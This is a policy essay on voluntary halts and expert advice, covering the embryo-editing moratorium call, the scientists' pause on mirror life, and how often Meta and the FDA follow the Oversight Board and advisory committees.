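In May 2025 three organisations called for a ten-year international moratorium on embryo editing: two professional societies, the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy (ISCT) and the American Society of Gene & Cell Therapy, and an industry group, the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine. The call followed a conference in Washington that March (Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium*, 2025). ISCT (2025) cited too little evidence of safety, few cases in which editing would help while other therapies were advancing, and no global agreement on the ethics.

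The organisations' members had little to give up. Companies in the alliance develop treatments for existing patients, and a scandal over edited babies could damage public trust in those treatments too. Some would also lose customers if embryo editing let parents prevent the diseases these companies treat. None of this makes the safety argument wrong, but it means an industry body was mainly asking other people to stop.

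The other people were a handful of new companies. Undark named three that had considered editing embryos for pregnancies:

- Preventive, which says it wants to find out whether editing can safely correct serious genetic conditions. It has considered working in the United Arab Emirates, the Wall Street Journal reported. Its investors include Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase.
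- Bootstrap Bio, which advertises the prospect of smarter and taller children. A co-founder said it might test gene editing on adults in Próspera, a lightly regulated zone in Honduras.
- Manhattan Genomics, which launched in August 2025 as the Manhattan Project and closed in March 2026 after what its co-founder, Cathy Tie, called "co-founder conflict".

Tie immediately started another company, Origin Genomics. Its launch statement said that it was "solely focused on research" and would operate only in the United States, under independent ethics review. That would keep it within the law. But the Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup* quotes Tie saying that she wanted to offer a broad range of heritable gene therapies. The centre, which campaigns against heritable editing, also reported that she saw state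 "Right to Try" laws as a way round the federal prohibitions. Those laws are meant to give patients access to experimental treatments, and they could not repeal the federal rider. By May 2026 Tie was telling the Guardian "There is no way to stop this" (Kleeman, 2026, *‘There is no way to stop this’*).

None of the companies had announced a pregnancy when Undark described them in April 2026. Berry told the Berkeley conference in June 2025 that with enough money "you could probably get this done" abroad within 12 to 24 months. The three organisations estimated that the necessary safety research would take much more than a decade. Some evidence supports the organisations. Chemical & Engineering News reported in June 2026 that, according to ISCT, base editing in human embryos had fixed some mutations and created others.

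The start-ups did not convene the summits or the 2025 meeting, and the moratorium call gives them no reason to stop unless investors, doctors or legislators act on it. In November 2025 the three organisations asked for "enforceable global governance" (ISCT, *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing*, 2025). They repeated their earlier call because reports of commercial plans had continued, so the first call had evidently not been enough. In August 2026, *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (Smith and Hunt, 2026) repeated the case for a moratorium of at least ten years.

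### Mirror life

Many of life's molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other like a pair of hands. Living things use only one form to build their DNA and only one to build their proteins. Chemists can make some of the mirror-image versions, which could be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. Mirror life would be an organism made entirely of these mirror-image molecules. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) distinguishes mirror molecules, which chemists already study, from mirror life, "which currently does not exist".

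A few scientists had hoped to create mirror life. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation gave two grants, worth nearly $4 million in total, for work towards mirror cells at Yale and the University of California, San Diego (Congressional Research Service, 2025). The research attracted people curious about how life works, and mirror cells might also have made mirror-image drugs.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria might escape many of the immune defences of people, animals and plants (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024, *Confronting risks of mirror life*). The viruses and other predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not be able to attack mirror bacteria. The group could not rule out lethal infections across a large share of species, including humans. Most of its members had at first doubted that the risk was serious. Creating mirror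 bacteria had been a long-term goal for some of them, and Kate Adamala, the first author, had worked towards mirror cells herself, according to Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*.

"Confronting risks of mirror life" recommended that nobody create mirror organisms, even with built-in safeguards, unless compelling evidence showed that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. It asked funders to refuse such work and governments to consider controls on the most important precursors. It proposed no new restrictions on mirror molecules for medicine or on most research into ordinary synthetic cells.

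They distrusted safeguards because laboratories have accidents even at high containment and because, once one group had made a safe version, others could make an unsafe one. Weakened bacteria, the solution at Asilomar, would therefore not reassure them. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) warned in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* that researchers could not loosen the rules step by step either, because it might already be too late for containment after the first successful experiment.

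### The response since 2024

The people most directly interested in building mirror cells seem to have stopped quickly. Two of the 38 authors wrote in Think Global Health in 2025 that, as far as their team knew, all research with that goal had halted. After a meeting at Asilomar in February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement against creating mirror life unless future research convincingly showed that it would not pose severe risks. A larger conference followed at the Institut Pasteur in Paris that June, and further meetings were planned in Manchester and Singapore.

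Some of the authors also helped set up the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a nonprofit that asked the US National Academies to hold a workshop on the subject. In March 2026 the United Nations' Scientific Advisory Board concluded that the ability to develop mirror life was growing, and that further progress could let a wider range of people attempt it. In July, *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) reported that no group was known to be working on mirror organisms.

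None of these statements stops a laboratory from trying. Kalra and colleagues, at the research organisation RAND, think some scientists might go ahead because they reject the warnings or believe they can control the risk. A state might think it could use mirror life as a weapon. Kalra and colleagues recommend that the United States work with China and promise not to develop mirror life even if it suspects another country of doing so. Six of the hydrogen bomb advisers had made a similarly unconditional proposal, but Truman said Soviet behaviour left no choice. The argument for matching a rival is weaker for mirror life, because a country that released mirror bacteria could not expect to protect its own people or crops.

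### Is the danger overstated?

In *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*, Cara (2026) asked experts in several fields. One answered "not at all", because nobody had come close to making mirror life. That is a good reason not to worry about an accident this year. The 38 authors agree that the technology is at least ten years away, but they want action before it arrives.

Richard Robinson, a materials scientist at Cornell, raised a better objection. He pointed out that a mirror bacterium would need a complete set of compatible mirror-image parts, and that nobody knows whether it would survive or compete outside controlled conditions. The panel based its concern partly on experiments with single mirror proteins, which the immune system handles poorly, and partly on inference about whole organisms, and it conceded that its analysis was uncertain. The two sides disagree about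 how much evidence a halt should require when the possible harm is enormous and nobody can test for it directly without creating a mirror bacterium.

Researchers can narrow the uncertainty by studying how immune systems react to mirror molecules and by developing ways to detect mirror organisms. Nield (2026), in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity*, reported progress on detection in November. The case for the halt would weaken if immune systems coped well, but this would have to be shown in many species, and the authors did not say how much evidence would be enough.

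A halt could also damage useful research. Chemists make ever larger mirror molecules for medicine, and some of these would also bring a mirror cell closer. The two writers in Think Global Health admitted that it was unclear where to draw the line or who would enforce it. The American suspension of pathogen research in 2025 included many tuberculosis projects, so chemists have reason to ask for a precise rule. A ban on building a whole mirror organism would barely affect their work, but controls on its components might restrict it considerably, depending on which ones a government chose.

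### Stopping early or late

Boy Vijlbrief, a medical ethicist in Rotterdam, described the general problem to Undark as the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, governments have room to control it but don't know what it will do. By the time they know, it may be too widespread to change.

Gene editors met at Napa about three years after the first papers on CRISPR as an editing tool. By then laboratories around the world had the tool, fertility clinics had the skills to handle embryos, and one team had edited some. Lucas Harrington, who later co-founded Preventive, estimated in 2024 that editing an embryo might cost only a few thousand dollars. Anyone who wanted to go ahead needed a willing clinic and a permissive country. The gene editors were in a position closer to that of OpenAI, which could not stop two graduates from replicating GPT-2, than to that of the few laboratories that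 could join DNA in 1974.

Several of the people who called for a halt to mirror life might have built it themselves. They had no product, customers or investors, and they could keep working on mirror molecules. By stopping, they gave up a research ambition and some future grants. Geoengineering firms moved ahead while university teams waited for approval, but a firm that wanted to build a mirror cell would face years of expensive research with no obvious way to make money.

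The weakness of an early halt is that it must last much longer. The biologists of 1974 waited seven months. Experts think mirror life could become possible in 10 to 30 years. By then, many of the 38 authors will have retired, and better tools may have made the work cheaper. He Jiankui acted less than three years after the 2015 summit, when most of the people who wrote its condition were still active and well known in the field.

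A warning from inside the small field of mirror-life research appears to have ended the known projects within months. Nobody could have made a mirror organism in those two years even by ignoring the warning, so the absence of one is not evidence that the recommendation worked. For the same reason, we don't yet know whether the halt would hold if researchers were tempted to break it. It will face a harder test if researchers learn to build an ordinary cell from non-living parts, because anyone who rejects the warning would then be much closer to making a mirror organism.

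## How often advice is followed, from panels that vote often

Researchers have had little chance so far to break the halt on mirror life, so it cannot show how often developers follow such advice. Most of the other famous cases cannot show this either, because people remember them for what went wrong or what was lost. Two bodies give advice often and publicly enough for someone to count the routine cases too.

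Meta's Oversight Board has made more than 300 recommendations to the company that created it. The outside committees that advise the FDA on medicines voted on a similar number of regulatory questions between 2010 and 2021.

The Oversight Board is close to a developer-convened panel, although it mostly judges how Meta moderates posts and rarely considers whether the company should launch a product. The FDA committees advise a regulator instead of a developer, but a vote against a new drug is advice to keep it off the market.

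### Counting the Oversight Board's recommendations

Meta's Oversight Board received 558,235 appeals in 2024 and issued 65 decisions. The Board often adds recommendations about the underlying policy to its binding rulings on posts. Meta must respond to these recommendations publicly within 60 days but may reject them. In May 2026, Meta extended the Board's funding through 2028, according to Reuters' *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028* (2026).

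The Board's staff do their own counting and want published proof before they record a recommendation as implemented. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) gives the position on 18 August 2025:

| Status | Recommendations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Implemented, with published proof | 60 | 19% |
| Partly implemented, with published proof | 47 | 15% |
| Meta reports progress | 89 | 28% |
| Meta says it has done this or already does, without published proof | 47 | 15% |
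| Declined | 34 | 11% |
| Declined after Meta studied whether it was feasible | 12 | 4% |
| Omitted or reframed in Meta's response | 26 | 8% |

These rows add up to 315, although the Board gives a total of 317. The Board's headline figure is that 74% of recommendations have been implemented, are in progress, or describe work Meta says it already does. The first four rows add up to 77%. Both figures are more than double the 34% of recommendations for which the Board had proof of full or partial implementation.

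Meta's own count is more favorable. In *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the company wrote that it had committed to "implementing or exploring the feasibility of implementing" 80% of the 326 recommendations it had answered by the end of 2025. Meta can still decline a recommendation after agreeing to explore it, as it had done with 12.

Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations* lists 21 responses dated between January and early June 2026. The company agreed to four recommendations in full and nine in part, was assessing three, and said it was already doing four others. It refused one, a request for a separate set of rules on AI-generated content. It had not marked any of the 21 as complete.

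A recommendation can also go years without being fully carried out. After Brazil's 2022 election, the Oversight Board asked Meta to develop a way of measuring how well it protects elections, and to share the results. In October 2026, the Board complained that Meta still published figures such as the number of accounts removed, which do not show whether its enforcement works (Oversight Board, 2026).

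Most of the recommendations are requests to explain a rule, audit a system or improve a label. Meta can agree to many of these without giving up a product or much revenue, so its overall record is weak evidence of how it would respond to advice to stop something.

Meta did stop one practice on the Oversight Board's advice. It had been removing posts that used the Arabic word "shaheed", roughly "martyr", about people it had designated as dangerous. The word accounted for more removals than any other. The Board recommended allowing it unless the post showed signs of violence or praised a designated person or group, and Meta effectively ended the blanket ban in 2024. The Board later found that, among posts with over 50,000 views, the daily number containing the word had risen by 19.5%. This only compared the periods before and after the change, so events in the Middle East may explain some of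 the rise. Meta had asked for the Board's opinion on this policy, and removing fewer posts was probably an easy change to accept.

### Advice to withhold Community Notes

The Board's clearest recommendation to withhold a product concerns Community Notes, which lets users attach context to misleading posts. Other users rate each proposed note, and an algorithm publishes it if enough people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. In January 2025 Meta announced that this system would replace professional fact-checking in the United States. Meta did not consult the Board first, according to Engadget's *Oversight Board tells Meta expanding Community Notes outside of US poses 'significant'*. Neither count therefore includes this change, one of Meta's largest to its moderation, as advice accepted or refused.

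Meta asked the Oversight Board which countries to leave out when it expanded Community Notes abroad. In *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* (March 2026), the Board advised against introducing notes in countries in crisis or prolonged conflict, where armed groups might manipulate the ratings to spread propaganda. It also advised Meta to initially leave out countries with a history of large disinformation networks. In repressive countries, it advised Meta to wait until it could show that it protected contributors' identities, had tested those protections against attack, and had a clear policy for police requests.

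In June, Meta promised in its *Community Notes PAO* to implement this recommendation "in part". It would consider the Board's criteria and keep the Board informed, but it did not promise to exclude any country. On 9 September, it announced tests in 16 Latin American countries, including Venezuela and Nicaragua, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026). Meta hoped that notes would eventually make its fact-checking programme there unnecessary.

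The next day the Oversight Board (2026) replied that the risks it had described "certainly exist in some of the countries" on the list. It had not yet received the first report it had requested on Meta's criteria for moving from testing to a full launch. It also urged Meta not to treat notes as a replacement for fact-checking, which the notes often rely on. Its March opinion had made no recommendation about keeping fact-checkers because Meta had not asked about that.

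Meta has not clearly overridden the advice. The Board wanted tests before any launch and gave the company credit for running them. Bell (2026), in *Meta is testing Community Notes in Latin America. Fact checkers are worried*, reports that during the test users do not see the notes and fact-checking continues. Meta's main decision, where to publish notes, is still to come.

The Board's count of implemented recommendations may not show whether Meta followed the advice. The Board said it would consider this recommendation implemented once Meta submitted a first report explaining how it had weighed the risks in each country and how it would use new data to reassess them. Meta could submit that report, launch in a country the Board would have excluded, and still have the recommendation counted as implemented.

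### How often the FDA agrees with its committees

FDA committees vote on more definite questions, such as whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks, but the agency does not have to follow the vote. The fullest study is *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, by Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023). They read the minutes of 409 meetings held from 2010 to 2021 and compared the votes with what the FDA had done by 30 November 2022. After leaving out ties, votes replaced by later ones, and a few cases they could not classify, they found that the FDA's action matched the vote in 88% of the remaining 298 cases.

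Other studies found broadly similar rates. Daval and colleagues cite the results for 1997–2006, 2008–2015 and 2017–2022, and *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* provides the 2017–2021 figure.

| Period | What the researchers compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1997–2006 | Decisions on new drugs | 72% |
| 2008–2015 | Committee votes and FDA actions | 78% |
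| 2010–2021 | 298 votes on approvals, safety and withdrawals | 88% |
| 2017–2021 | 88 meetings on approvals and safety | 85% |
| 2017–2022 | 133 approval decisions | 86% |

The researchers counted different kinds of decision and followed them for different lengths of time, so the figures do not establish that the FDA has become more likely to follow its panels' advice. The 2008–2015 study followed each case for a year and found that when the FDA disagreed with a panel, the FDA was usually more cautious. Daval and colleagues followed drugs for longer and found that the FDA was usually less cautious than the panels it disagreed with.

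### What an 88% agreement rate can hide

Suppose a committee votes on 100 products, favouring 90 and opposing 10. The agency approves all 90, and also approves six of the 10 that the committee opposed. It has agreed with the committee on 94 products:

(90 + 4) / 100 = 94%

The agency usually follows the committee's advice, but it has overridden 60% of the votes against a product. The overall rate of agreement is high because the committee usually votes in favor, and the agency has had little reason to refuse a product that its experts supported.

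The same effect appears, less dramatically, in the FDA's decisions on new drugs:

| Committee's vote | Number of votes | Later approved | Not approved | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For approval | 147 | 142 | 5 | 97% |
| Against approval | 60 | 20 | 40 | 67% |
| Total | 207 | 162 | 45 | 88% |

The panels voted for approval in 147 of these 207 cases, so an agency that approved every drug would still have agreed with them 71% of the time. The row for votes against approval is the relevant one for halts, and a third of the drugs in it reached the market anyway.

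Counting all 20 of those approvals as overrides would be unfair to the FDA, because half of the drugs approved after a negative vote took more than about 700 days to win approval, and by then the company may have produced better evidence. Within a year of the vote, the agency approved only 8 of 66 drugs that a committee had opposed, or 12%. The table leaves out six of these 66 drugs, which later won a second vote. The true override rate is probably between 12% and 33%, but finding it would require checking whether each company had answered the committee's objections.

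In three cases, the advisers set an easily checked condition, voting to delay decisions on the cancer drugs selinexor and olaparib, and on a new use of a third, pembrolizumab, until trial results arrived. The FDA waited for the pembrolizumab results but approved the other two drugs without waiting for theirs.

The FDA could have asked the committees to vote again whenever new evidence came in, but it did so for only six of the drugs that a committee had first opposed. All six won the second vote, and the FDA approved them. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a review of the research, suggests that the agency avoids reconvening committees to protect its reputation. This is an interpretation of Daval and colleagues' results, and their counts cannot test it. Preparing a meeting also takes a lot of time and money.

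Votes on removing a medicine already on sale are closer to a request to halt, but there were few of them. Committees voted on eight drugs or uses that the FDA had approved early on limited evidence, and recommended withdrawing four. The agency acted in line with all four recommendations. It also sought to withdraw two that the advisers wanted to keep. But when a committee voted to end over-the-counter sales of epinephrine for nebulisers, the agency refused.

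Agreement also doesn't prove that the advice changed anything. Daval and colleagues point out that the advisers may have persuaded the FDA, predicted its decision, or served on a committee the agency arranged to get the answer it wanted.

### Aducanumab

The FDA's best-known override of its advisers was its approval of aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that Biogen revived after stopping two trials in 2019. One trial seemed to show a benefit and the other did not. On 6 November 2020 the agency asked its advisers whether the favourable trial could be the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten voted no, one was uncertain and nobody voted yes.

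The FDA approved aducanumab on 7 June 2021 because it clears amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's. The agency judged that this was reasonably likely to help patients, an argument the committee had not voted on. Approval came only seven months after the vote, so new trial results do not explain the disagreement.

Three committee members resigned within days. One of them, Aaron Kesselheim of Harvard Medical School, called it probably the worst drug approval decision in recent American history. He also co-wrote the study by Daval and colleagues. He was not a neutral observer of the FDA, but the study's counts come from public records that others can check.

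The FDA did not reverse the approval after the resignations, whereas Axon paused its drone project on the day most of its board left. In July 2021 the FDA narrowed the recommended use to people in the early stages of Alzheimer's, but Biogen could continue selling the drug. The greater obstacle was Medicare, the public insurer that covers most older Americans, which decided in 2022 to pay for aducanumab only for patients in clinical trials. Sales were tiny, and in January 2024 Biogen announced that it would give up the drug and concentrate on other Alzheimer's treatments. The committee's objections may have added to Medicare's doubts, but Biogen dropped the drug because it had lost paying customers.

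### Who chooses the experts, and when

A regulator can avoid overriding its advisers by asking them less often. FDA drug committees met 50 times in 2012 and 18 times in 2021. An earlier study that Daval and colleagues cite found that committees had reviewed more than half of the new drugs approved in 2010, compared with 6% in 2021. The pandemic may explain part of the decline, though the agency could hold meetings online. In September 2025, George Tidmarsh, then head of the FDA's drug centre, said he wanted to move away from committee meetings on individual drugs altogether.

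Under Marty Makary, who became commissioner in 2025, the FDA's leaders also began to assemble their own panels of experts to discuss subjects including antidepressants in pregnancy and hormone treatment for menopause. These panels did not vote, and critics complained that the organisers had mostly invited people who shared the leaders' views. In November 2025, four months after the panel on hormone treatment, the FDA announced that it would remove most of the strongest warnings from those products. Some specialists had wanted that change for years, and it may well have been right, but a regular committee would have voted on it in public.

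The FDA had always had some choice over who voted. In the 88 meetings from 2017 to 2021, half of the participants were temporary members. A majority of them agreed with the agency's eventual decision 87.5% of the time, compared with 80.7% for permanent members, a gap small enough to be due to chance. This gives little sign that the FDA was packing its committees in that period. Researchers could compare the two groups only because members' votes were on record, so they can't do the same for the newer panels, which have no votes to count.
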